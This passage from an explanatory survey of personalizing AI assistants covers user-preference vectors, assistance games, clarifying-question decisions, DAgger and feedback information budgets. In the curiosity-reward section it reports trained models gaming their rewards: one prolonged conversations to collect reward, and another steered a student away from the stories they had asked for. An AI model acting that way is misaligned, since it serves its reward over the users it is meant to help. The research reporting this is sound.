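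Then 28 volunteers each chose between the replies in 15 pairs, and PReF fitted a vector to each person's choices. The volunteers judged 15 more pairs without knowing that anything had changed. Each new pair contained GPT-4o's default reply and a version adapted to that volunteer. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is good evidence that real people liked the adapted replies. It is weaker evidence that each person needed their own version, because nobody judged replies adapted to someone else, and some of the changes may have appealed to almost everyone.

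Barreto and colleagues tested their version on synthetic users who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. After 10 answers from a new user, the model predicted about 70% of that user's choices, and 30 answers were enough for it to adapt well. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than chance when given the same 10 answers as examples in the context. Those models are old, and few people care how many adverbs a text has, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a current model would pick up a more natural taste.

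### More people or more answers from each

Developers who want to learn good features have to decide how to spend their budget for human judgements. Barreto and colleagues proved a bound that bears on this. Suppose $m$ people give $n$ answers each. For any given model, the gap between its average error on this data and its average error on the whole population is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

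$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

$W$ measures how much the error varies, on average, between one person's answers, and $B$ measures how much the average error varies between people. Extra answers from the same people reduce only the part of the bound that contains $W$. Adding more people shrinks the whole bound to zero, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$.

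The difference is large. In the table, the guarantee holds with at least 95% probability ($\delta = 0.05$), error is measured from 0 to 1, and $W$ and $B$ are both set to an illustrative value of 0.05.

| People | Answers from each | Total answers | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.075 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.074 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.021 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.009 |

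Collecting unlimited answers from 100 people barely improves on collecting 100 answers from each, because the model still has no data on anyone else's taste. For a fixed total number of answers, the bound is lowest when each person answers only once.

Taken literally, that would be bad advice for building user vectors. The bound limits how misleading the training results can be, but a model can predict badly even when its training results aren't misleading. To learn that people who like brevity also tend to dislike formality, the system needs at least two answers from the same person. A sensible reading is that developers should recruit many people and ask each a moderate number of questions.

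The theory also implies that if everyone agrees, a personalized model can't beat one that treats everyone the same, and will generally need more data to do as well.

### Small gains on real people's choices

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Meta and the University of Washington, uses the same factorization but requires a user's weights to be non-negative and add up to one. It reported large gains over a shared reward model, including ten percentage points for new users in PRISM, a figure that later work has undermined.

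Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found a bug in the code released with LoRe. The code stored each preferred reply as ordinary text but each rejected reply as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks around it. A model could therefore identify the preferred reply from the punctuation. Correcting the format cut LoRe's accuracy in their tests from about 98% to about 59%, the same as the general-purpose reward model it was built on. They say the LoRe team confirmed in private correspondence that the bug affected the published results.

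*Meta reward modelling* is meant to get more from the same few answers by learning where the user vector should start. In the two-feature example it started at (0, 0), but another starting point might suit most people better. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, learn the starting point by simulating new users. The software takes a person from the training data, updates the weights with one step on a small part of that person's answers, and tests the result on the rest. It then adjusts the starting weights and the features so that the same step would have worked better. It also gives extra importance to people whose choices it predicts badly.

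Cai and colleagues also ran LoRe themselves. The table shows how often each system correctly predicted the choices of new users. In the Reddit data, paid annotators chose between summaries of posts, and the figures come from the version with 100 training answers from each earlier annotator.

| System | Whose choices | Answers per new user | Shared model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe, as published | Simulated (PersonalLLM) | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
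| LoRe, as published | Real (Reddit) | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| LoRe, as published | Real (PRISM) | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| LoRe, run again | Real (Reddit) | 50 | 67.8% | 68.6% |
| LoRe, run again | Real (PRISM) | about 3 conversations | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| Meta reward modelling | Real (Reddit) | 50 | 67.8% | 69.0% |
| Meta reward modelling | Real (PRISM) | about 3 conversations | 64.2% | 64.9% |

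Meta reward modelling gained about one percentage point over the shared model. Building it on a newer reward model raised its scores slightly, to 69.6% and 65.2%, but the table reports its scores with the older one because most of the competing systems used that.

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether the personal part of a user vector improves predictions. They split each vector into an average shared by everyone and the user's deviation from it, then set all the deviations to zero for 200 people from Community Alignment, a collection of choices from five countries. These people had typically made about 225 choices each. Accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The average alone was still three points more accurate than the original reward model, so training had found a better average but no usable individual differences. For people outside the training data, fitting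 a deviation from five answers made predictions about one point worse, and even with 50 answers it never beat the average.

On the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets, a user's own vector predicted that user's choices about as well as another user's vector did. A method that can't detect individual tastes would give the same result, so the researchers tested theirs on data with preferences they had planted. In synthetic data, the user's own vector did 40 percentage points better than another user's. The method also recovered opposite preferences that the researchers had inserted into PRISM's data.

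So far, the large gains have come mostly from simulated users whose tastes the researchers built in, and the gains on real people's recorded choices are very small. People may still have individual tastes in replies that these systems missed. The systems all took their features from a reward model that had already learned to predict one general taste, and Barreto and colleagues' failed shortcut suggests that such a model may discard the details on which people differ. PRISM's participants also talked about whatever they liked, so their choices may have depended more on content than on style. Drafts of similar emails would be a better test of taste in style because the content would vary less.

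### Replacing the vector with a summary

A short list of numbers may be too crude to represent a user. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes PLUS, which represents each user with a written summary. One language model writes the summary from the user's past conversations. A reward model then takes the summary and two possible replies and predicts which reply the user will choose.

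The two models train in alternation. The reward model learns to predict users' choices from the current summaries, and the summarizer earns more reward when its summary leads the reward model to give the user's actual choice a higher probability. Training on data from many people thus teaches the summarizer which details help predict a user's choices. In a toy test, half the users wanted to talk about cats and half about dogs. Before training, the summarizer wrote that one user liked "short, factual information", and after training it wrote that the user was interested in cats.

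In another part of the toy test, systems trained only on cats and dogs had to predict the choices of new users who preferred either birds or rabbits. PLUS was right 94% of the time, a reward model that read the raw history 73%, and VPL 45%, which is no better than guessing. VPL's vector could not represent an interest in rabbits, which PLUS's summarizer could state in words. The margins of error were around ten points, far smaller than the gap between PLUS and VPL.

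Real people were again much harder to predict. Nam and colleagues trained PLUS on 1,000 PRISM participants, using five conversations from each to predict choices in a sixth. Its accuracy was 62.9%, compared with 59.8% for a shared reward model. PLUS and the other personalized models did poorly for participants outside the training data.

The summaries can also go into another model's context. When GPT-4o had PLUS summaries of 308 new participants, its replies won 72% of comparisons against its default replies. But the researchers chose the winners with a reward model they had trained on participants' survey answers about what they wanted, and the participants never saw the replies.

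Users can read and correct these summaries, as they can the notes in a memory store, but PLUS also trains the model that writes them. On two sets of simulated preferences, summaries from a small trained model led to better predictions than summaries from GPT-4o without this training.

### Updating a prefix during use

Most of these systems fit a user once and then stop, but an assistant has to keep learning. *Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft and several universities, presents TAP-PER, which gives each user a *prefix* of 32,768 numbers. The software places this prefix in front of each request, and the language model processes it as if it were eight extra words. A per-user adapter in the same comparison had about 4.2 million numbers, roughly 130 times as many.

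TAP-PER adds a second prefix that depends on the request. A shared network compares the request with every item in the user's history and combines the most relevant ones, giving less weight to older items. This requires storing a numerical record of the history, which takes about 8 megabytes for 1,000 items, far more than the user's own prefix.

TAP-PER was 75.1% accurate on a film-tagging task, compared with 59.5% for the same model without personalization. Accuracy fell to 65.7% without the user's own prefix and to 71.4% without the reduced weight for older items.

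To imitate learning in use, Cao and colleagues trained TAP-PER on the first half of each user's history and then fed it the rest in five batches. They compared two ways of updating:

- Updating only the user's prefix worked steadily for writing titles of academic papers, where each user had a long history. It helped less with film tags, where each batch held only a few examples.
- Updating the shared parts as well came within about one percentage point of retraining the whole system from scratch, on both tasks.

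The better method can fail the test of specificity because it also updates parts of the model that every user shares. An assistant that updates only the prefix passes the test but learns slowly from a user who gives little feedback. The history in these experiments was clean and in order, while a real user's feedback may be late, careless or contradictory.

### A user unlike anyone in the data

The main assumption behind all these designs is that a new user's taste is a mixture of tastes already in the data. They can handle unusual mixtures. For example, if the features include brevity and formality, a user vector can describe someone who wants very short, very formal emails even if nobody in the training data wanted that combination.

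The system can't learn a taste that its features leave out, however many answers the user gives. Suppose the office worker can't stand exclamation marks, and no feature responds to them. Two drafts that differ only in their exclamation marks then have identical features, so $\Delta = (0, 0)$ and the predicted probability is 0.50 whatever the user vector is. Adding features makes such gaps rarer, but each new feature adds another weight to estimate. With 40 answers per user, PReF's predictions improved little beyond six features.

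Restrictions on the weights can also prevent a model from representing some people. LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, so it can represent a user who ignores a feature but not one who dislikes it. In Eldagla and colleagues' synthetic data, where many users had opposite tastes, LoRe with a single feature predicted 51% of choices correctly, while a version that allowed negative weights predicted 89%.

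Average accuracy can hide users whom a system serves badly, so Cai and colleagues also looked at the tenth of PRISM participants whose choices their model predicted worst. For new users in this group, the model was right 38% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, and the competing systems did even worse. Much of this could be bad luck, rather than the model having these users' tastes backwards. If every participant had ten test comparisons and the model had a 65% chance of getting each one right, the unluckiest tenth would still average about 37%. It takes more answers from a user to tell whether their tastes are unusual or the low score was chance.

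A written note would work immediately for the exclamation marks. A user vector could handle the common differences between people, and notes could cover what the features miss.

### When taste depends on the recipient

A single weight for formality can't represent the office worker's preference for informal drafts to colleagues and formal drafts to clients. If the worker chooses the informal draft ten times for colleagues and the formal draft ten times for clients, the best-fitting weight is zero, which would mean that the worker doesn't care about formality.

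The features can fix this because they depend on the request as well as the reply. For example, a feature could score +1 for a formal draft to a client or an informal draft to a colleague, and −1 for the reverse. A weight of 1 on this feature makes the reward for the right style 2 higher than for the wrong one, which gives an 88% chance of predicting each of the twenty choices correctly. Bose and colleagues show that one version of PAL, an earlier system, is a special case of their formula. In that version, each user has an ideal kind of reply that shifts with the request.

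Such a feature has to be learned from other people's data, however, so training will find it only if many earlier users also varied their style by recipient and their requests made clear who the recipient was. "Reply to Sam" doesn't show whether Sam is a colleague or a client, so the software would have to add that from the worker's contacts.

Less common habits need separate weights for each situation. With five features and four kinds of recipient, the user vector grows from five weights to twenty, and the worker has to correct enough emails to each kind of recipient to fit them. TAP-PER avoids a fixed list of situations by looking for similar items in the user's history, which should work well for the hundredth email to a client. When the user writes to a client for the first time, the history contains only informal notes to colleagues, so the assistant has to rely on what it learned about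 writing to clients from other people's data.

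## Treating the user's goal as unknown and asking about it

An assistant that is unsure what its user wants can assign a probability to each possibility and use these to decide whether to act, ask or wait. For a first letter to a client, it might put 70% on a formal letter and 30% on an informal one, rather than simply assuming the user wants a formal one. PAHF's clarifying questions are a simple version of this. A fuller version also considers how much harm a mistake would do and how much trouble a question would cause the user.

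### One reward, known only to the user

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues described this situation as a game with two players, a human and a robot, who both receive the same reward. Researchers now usually call it an *assistance game*. It consists of:

- a set of situations, and a set of actions for each player
- a rule for how the situation changes once the players have acted
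- a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the situation $s$, the human's action $a^H$, the robot's action $a^R$, and $\theta$, which stands for what the human wants
- starting probabilities for $\theta$, which both players know, although only the human knows its actual value
- a discount factor for later rewards.

The robot's objective is always to maximize the human's reward, and learning changes only its estimate of that reward. If the robot learns from someone's morning routine that they like coffee, it will make them coffee, not seek out coffee for itself.

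Because the robot doesn't know $\theta$, everything the human does becomes evidence about it. If $b(\theta)$ is the robot's current probability for a goal, its probability after seeing the human's action is

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$$

where $\pi^H$ is the robot's model of how a person with that goal would behave. Suppose the assistant gives a 50% probability to the user wanting no greeting in notes to a new colleague, and it writes a draft with one. A user who wants no greeting deletes it 60% of the time and is otherwise in too much of a hurry. A user who likes greetings deletes it 5% of the time. If the user deletes the greeting, the probability that they want none rises to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.05), or 92%. If they leave it in, the probability falls to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.95), or 30%. The deletion is stronger evidence because the model allows for hurried users.

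The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to the human and a paperclip 0.49. Working alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would conclude that the human much prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, those two items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

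An experienced user might correct a small flaw they would normally ignore, just to teach the assistant. Older methods for inferring goals from behaviour assume that people act as if nobody were learning from them, so these methods would misread such a correction.

### When to send, ask or wait

Suppose the assistant has an email ready to send. Sending it is worth +10 if the user wants it sent and −40 if they don't, and asking costs 2 in time and attention. Leaving it unsent is worth 0. If $p$ is the probability that the user wants it sent, then

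$$\text{send} = 10p - 40(1-p), \qquad \text{ask} = 10p - 2$$

Asking avoids the loss of 40 because the assistant doesn't send the email if the user says no.

| Probability that the user wants it sent | Send now | Ask first | Leave unsent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −35 | −1 | 0 |
| 70% | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| 90% | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| 98% | 9 | 7.8 | 0 |

If there is a 70% chance that the user wants an email sent, an assistant that sends it without asking would lose 5 on average. Asking is the best choice between 20% and 95%. Below 20%, a question isn't worth the interruption, and above 95%, the assistant should send the email without asking.

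The upper limit on $p$, above which the assistant should act without asking, depends only on the loss from a question and the loss from a mistake. If these losses are $c$ and $L$, acting is better than asking when $L(1-p) < c$, or $p > 1 - c/L$. For a draft that the user will read anyway, the loss from a mistake might be only 3, so with $c = 2$ the assistant should write it without asking once $p$ is above 33%. The same assistant can therefore choose wording without asking at a level of confidence where it would still ask before sending.

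In *Value of Information* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues apply the general form of this calculation to language models. The value of a question $q$ is how much its answer should improve the assistant's best available choice:

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

Here $V(b)$ is the value of the best choice under the current probabilities $b$, and $b_y$ is what those probabilities become after the answer $y$. The assistant asks the question with the highest value after subtracting its cost, and asks nothing if that value isn't positive for any question. In the email example, asking is worth 7 before subtracting the cost when $p$ is 70%, but only 4 when $p$ is 90%, because sending is already a fairly good choice at 90%.

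This differs from asking the question that reduces uncertainty most. Asking which city the client lives in might remove a lot of uncertainty without changing the letter.

### Estimating the value of a question

Language models often don't ask about a user's goal without being prompted to. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gave models a block-stacking problem in which a robot knew only some of a person's goals. The models had to work out the rest, and none of them asked a question.

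*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that makes a model explicitly calculate whether a question is worth asking. The model writes several guesses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then proposes questions, simulates the user's answers under each guess, and estimates how good its next action would be after each answer. It asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

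In tests, REVOIR did cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users in its context, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did about six percentage points better than an agent that always asked.

REVOIR can also allow for the possibility that a user may correct a mistake without being asked. In a test with ambiguous factual questions, it relied more on corrections when the simulated user could give them. The total number of questions and corrections then fell, while it rose for every other method compared. Giving ordinary reasoning models more time to think didn't produce the same judgement. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at its higher reasoning settings, apparently because it spent the extra effort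 on composing an answer.

Dong and colleagues found that their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking a question. The tasks included guessing an animal, where success was worth 1, and diagnosing a disease, where it was worth 10. These results don't show how real users would react. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulated user against human annotators, who agreed with it on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. The researchers still list testing with real users as a next step.

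### Labelling the situations the learner reaches

A user's answers can also serve as training data, and it matters which situations they cover. An assistant trained only on the office worker's sent mail has examples from the situations the worker gets into, but none of what the worker would write to a client the assistant has just annoyed with a curt letter.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, addressed this with a method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation):

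1. An expert performs the task, and the learner trains to imitate the expert.
2. The learner performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert labels each situation the learner reached with the action they would have taken there.
4. The software adds these labels to all the earlier data, retrains the learner, and returns to step 2.

At the end, the developers keep whichever version does best in a separate test.

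Ross and colleagues tried this on a racing game whose track floats in space, with a human expert steering. A learner trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help, because they were nearly all alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. A learner trained with DAgger had stopped falling off after 15 rounds. Each round produced about 1,000 labels, so this took far more feedback than the office worker's twenty corrections a day.

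Compounding errors explain the difference. Suppose a learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ in situations the expert would reach. One error can lead it somewhere unfamiliar, where it makes more errors, so over $T$ steps it may make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes. If instead its error rate is $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.1% and $u = 1$, the two limits are 10 and 0.1.

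DAgger's guarantee concerns *regret*, which is how much worse the learner does than the best single policy it could have chosen in hindsight. If $\pi_i$ is its policy in round $i$ and $\ell_i$ measures errors in the situations that policy reached, the average regret over $N$ rounds is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i) \;-\; \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)$$

A *no-regret* learner drives this towards zero. Ross and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds, at least one of DAgger's policies makes hardly any more errors in the situations it leads to than the best policy available to the learner makes in the situations from all the rounds.

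The guarantee is limited to what is "available to the learner", so if no setting of the model's weights can reproduce the office worker's judgement more than 90% of the time, it allows an error rate of 10%. The proof also needs a no-regret learning method. Ross and colleagues get one by assuming a *strongly convex* loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, but training a large neural network doesn't satisfy that assumption. For the limit on total cost to be useful, the expert must also be able to recover from the learner's mistakes. An expert can steer a drifting kart back from the edge, but perhaps can't recover from a confidential email sent to the wrong client. Finally, the guarantee covers imitation of one fixed expert, whether or not the expert is right.

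Gwern's proposal for guardian angels builds on both assistance games and DAgger. Gwern reasons that if the user supplies the right answer after each error, the system need never make that error again. This goes further than DAgger's guarantee, which limits average errors but doesn't rule out repeating a particular one. Gwern would also save the user a great deal of work by having the system choose which situations to ask about, whereas DAgger's expert labels all of them. Gwern adds that everyday behaviour is so predictable that recording more of it soon reveals little, while an unusual question can bring out preferences that would never otherwise come up.

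### Building houses with a hidden plan

For years, researchers had solved only tiny assistance games, with perhaps ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a version of the building game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together on a small grid, and only the person can see the plan. Both gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each wrong change.

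PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed to train an assistant that could help someone build a house without knowing the intended design. The assistant's early guesses about where blocks should go were mostly wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. One part of its neural network estimates which type of block belongs in each position, and another predicts what the person will do next. The system uses both predictions to simulate possible continuations and pick a promising action, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero plans chess moves. With a simulated builder, its assistant placed about 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best PPO assistant, and the builder's own actions fell from 200 to 158.

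After a practice round, sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for a model trained by imitation. AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. Participants were impressed that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed other wrong ones too.

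This is good evidence that an assistant can infer a real person's goal from what they do and from their corrections. But the researchers assigned the plans, so the participants weren't expressing their own tastes. The assistant also started afresh with each new house and couldn't ask questions in words. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch, but haven't tested, a way to apply the method to chat assistants, with one language model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it.

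### Rewarding a model for finding out about its user

In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025), Wan, Wu and colleagues trained a language model to learn about its user during a conversation. After each exchange, a second model estimates the probability of each possible type of user. The chat model earns extra reward for raising the probability of the true type, $u^*$:

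$$r_t = p_{t+1}(u^*) - p_t(u^*)$$

If a question raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the model gets a reward of 0.4 immediately instead of at the end of the conversation.

In the main test, a model taught simulated students who each preferred one of two learning styles. Another language model compared these conversations with those of a model trained without the curiosity reward. The version that used the formula above won 75% of comparisons on personalization but only 40% on conversation quality. A version that rewarded the change in the logarithm of the probability did better overall, winning 74% on personalization and 57.5% on quality. In the talk *Personalization and pluralistic alignment of LLMs via reinforcement learning fine-tuning*, Jaques reports that a model trained this way can adapt to new users, while the ordinary version can't.

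Small changes to the reward led to bad behavior. When the model was rewarded for the estimate's accuracy at each turn, rather than its improvement, it learned to prolong the conversation to collect more reward. Under the formula above, the rewards add up to the final probability minus the initial one, so extra turns alone earn nothing. Another version rewarded certainty about the user's type, whether or not the estimate was correct. The teacher then pushed students towards hands-on activities, even after one student had asked for stories.

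Wan and colleagues used only simulated users with simple traits. Their best rewards also require knowing each user's true type during training. Developers can assign a type to a simulated student, but they have no such label for a real person.

### The cost of planning and the model of the user

Calculating the best policy for an assistance game is generally intractable, because the robot has to plan for every way the world might change and every way its beliefs about the user's goal might change. Systems such as REVOIR make the calculation feasible by looking only one question ahead, but they can miss pairs of questions that are useful only if both are asked. AssistanceZero used learned predictions to make a large game manageable, though it needed a fast simulator and thousands of practice games.

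*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games in which one well-chosen human action reveals the goal, so the robot can calculate its best response exactly. The paper also illustrates a more serious difficulty: the robot's model of how people choose may be wrong.

In their example, a person and a robot are finishing a small block structure. For the shape the person wants, the next block has to go at the side. For another shape, it could go at the side or on top. The robot starts with a 30% probability for the wanted shape, and it assumes that someone who wanted the other shape would choose either position equally often. When the person puts the block at the side, the probability of the wanted shape becomes

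$$\frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5} \approx 0.46$$

This is still below half, so the robot completes the wrong shape. Putting the block on top would only confirm its mistake, so the person has no move that would correct it.

To solve this, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that assumes people choose their actions partly to be understood. Someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top, because that would have made their choice clear, so the robot can take a block at the side as clear evidence of the wanted shape. Other researchers have worried that such a robot would misinterpret people who aren't trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it still responds more readily to what people do, which gives them more control. Letting the person say "no, the other one" would also solve the problem in the block example.

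Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight different simulated builders to test how much the model of the user matters. The two builders that simply maximized reward finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Assistants trained with these unrealistically efficient builders did worst. The best assistants were trained with builders that combined planning with imitation of real people, based on recordings of only five participants. So developers can improve a poor model of human choice with a modest amount of data, at least for building houses. But for people's wider preferences, it has been proven that behaviour alone can't fully determine what someone wants.

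### Users who tire of questions

The usual response to complaints about too many questions is to include the annoyance in the cost $c$. REVOIR, for example, lets the user set a word budget, and the cost rises once a question or answer exceeds it. But a fixed cost is a crude measure, because the same question is more disruptive in the middle of difficult work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites experiments showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do their task.

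An assistant that remembers answers also has more reason to ask than it does in the single-email calculation. When the assistant is 97% sure, sending one email is worth 8.5 and asking first is worth 7.7, so it should send. But suppose ten emails depend on the same preference and nobody would notice a mistake until all ten had gone out. Sending them without asking is worth 85, while asking once and saving the answer is worth 95. This favours asking early about preferences that come up often, and then not asking again.

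Tired users may also answer carelessly. *CAPTURE* allows for this by treating the user's reply as a signal that is sometimes wrong. If the office worker gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, asking about the email at 70% confidence is worth

$$0.7(1-e)\times 10 \;-\; 0.3\,e\times 40 \;-\; 2 \;=\; 5 - 19e$$

If one answer in twenty is wrong, the question is still worth about 4. The assistant would do better to leave the email unsent if more than about a quarter of the answers are wrong.

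## How much one person's feedback can teach

One person's feedback can quickly show an assistant which of several styles it already knows the person likes, but it contains far too little information to teach anything complicated from scratch. We can roughly estimate this limit from the office worker's twenty corrections a day.

### An information budget

A *bit* is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the assistant can partly predict the answer, it learns less from hearing it. When it expects a yes with probability $p$, the average information in the answer is

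$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A yes-or-no rating yields an average of 1 bit when the probability $p$ of a "yes" is 50%, and about 0.47 bits when $p$ is 90%. Most of the 0.47 comes from rare surprises, since an unexpected "no" carries 3.3 bits and the expected "yes" only 0.15. An assistant that predicts its user better therefore learns less from each rating. Careless answers also reduce what it learns. If the user presses the wrong button one time in ten, a rating yields only about 0.53 bits even when "yes" and "no" are equally likely.

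Suppose the office worker gives feedback twenty times a day, every day of the year.

| Type of feedback | Bits each | Bits per year |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, both equally likely | 1 | 7,300 |
| Yes or no, 90% predictable | 0.47 | about 3,400 |
| Written correction of 23 characters | about 23 | about 168,000 |

The last row is based on corrections as long as "too casual for a client" and on Claude Shannon's estimate, cited in Gwern's *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, that English text carries about one bit per character. The estimate is that low because readers can guess most letters from the ones before. By that measure, a year of ratings contains at most as much information as two or three pages of text. The figure for written corrections is also an upper limit. "Too casual for a client" and "not formal enough for a client" express the same preference, so some of the bits reflect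 only word choice. But people can say when a written correction applies, which they can't do with a rating.

The 63-megabyte adapter for a model with 8 billion weights holds about 500 million bits, almost 70,000 times as many as a year of ratings could supply and 3,000 times as many as a year of short written corrections could. Even TAP-PER's small prefix has 32,768 numbers, more than four for every rating in the year.

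Training can still work because the feedback only has to select among the possibilities the model's earlier training left open, not determine every weight. Ten perfectly informative answers can pick out one possibility in 1,024, and fifteen can pick out one in 32,768. PReF could fit a user vector with fifteen answers because other people's choices had already narrowed the question to a few features. In Deep TAMER, the agent had only four actions to choose from, and fifteen minutes of bowling produced about 1,000 signals, which the office worker would take fifty days to supply.

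Gwern quotes a similar argument about people from the psychologist and computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses, the connections between its cells, but a life lasts only about $10^9$ seconds. Hinton concludes that people must learn mostly by observing the world, without anyone telling them the right answer.

### Whether a person's tastes fit into a few thousand bits

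In the proposal for guardian angels, Gwern suggests that the main differences in people's personalities and moral values may take only "kilobits" (thousands of bits) to describe. If 1,000 bits were enough, the office worker could supply them in fifty days if every rating were perfectly informative, or in about 107 days if the ratings were 90% predictable.

The supporting argument in the earlier essay is that human traits vary along a fairly small number of dimensions and that many of them are correlated. Gwern estimates that IQ and personality tests contain 1 to 100 bits of information, yet their results predict a good deal about people's lives. This is only indirect evidence about assistants, because the essay is about how much information it would take to reconstruct a person, while an assistant also has to learn details that a personality test doesn't reveal, such as how someone likes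 to sign off an email.

Data on what people want from chatbots allows a more direct check. For *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model summarize the preferences of 5,000 people in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. The table shows the share of users with each preference. The last column gives the average information calculated from the three shares in each row.

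| Choice | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | No clear preference | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner or expert level | 24.1% | 59.8% | 16.1% | 1.36 |
| Concise or expansive | 36.0% | 49.9% | 14.1% | 1.43 |
| Casual or serious | 4.9% | 84.5% | 10.6% | 0.76 |
| Structured or free-form | 77.1% | 9.1% | 13.8% | 1.00 |

Describing a typical user on all four takes at most 4.6 bits. Even describing someone with 200 such habits, each varying across five kinds of recipient, would take only about 1,100 bits. Gwern's estimate therefore seems reasonable for tastes that a system already has a way to describe. The system has to get that way of describing them from other people's data, and a dislike that nobody else shares may take many more bits.

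The estimate doesn't cover private knowledge. Suppose the office worker has 200 clients and knows a paragraph of 500 characters about each. At one bit per character, that is 100,000 bits, or almost fourteen years of ratings. Gwern reports that the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated a person's whole memory in 1986 at around a billion bits, though much of that is knowledge people share, such as the meanings of words. An assistant can get private knowledge from the worker's files in seconds. The worker has to supply whatever isn't recorded, and written explanations convey it far better than ratings do.

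Skills can also take far more than kilobits. Gwern estimates that the network of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is about 300 megabytes, or 2.4 billion bits, before compression. A person can still teach a skill with little feedback if the learner has somewhere to practise. Hopper learned its backflip from 900 comparisons, at most 900 bits, because about 70 hours of simulated practice supplied the rest of the information. An email assistant has no simulated clients to practise on, but it can already write, and its training data covers the skills most office workers share well.

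Gwern also says the kilobits estimate holds only if the right data is collected. Suppose an assistant wants to find the longest email its user will tolerate, somewhere between 1 and 1,024 words. If it asks about 512 words, then 256 or 768, and keeps halving the range, it finds the limit in ten answers. If it learns from ten emails of random length instead, the range that remains averages about 170 words. Everyday use is like the second case or worse, because most emails are of ordinary length.

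### What users say when nobody asks them

Twenty corrections a day is an assumption, and records of real conversations show how realistic it is. In an early count, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, examined 223 English conversations with chatbots. They found 101 pieces of feedback, spread over 77 of the conversations:

- 37 times, the user repeated or rephrased the request.
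- 24 times, the user asked for a clarification.
- 18 times, the user said what was wrong or how to fix it.
- 13 times, the user said only that something was wrong.
- 9 times, the user expressed approval.

Users correct a chatbot to get a better answer but gain little by thanking it, so an assistant that learned only from praise would have very little to learn from. Fewer than one in five pieces of this feedback explained the problem, so the estimate for written corrections is probably too high.

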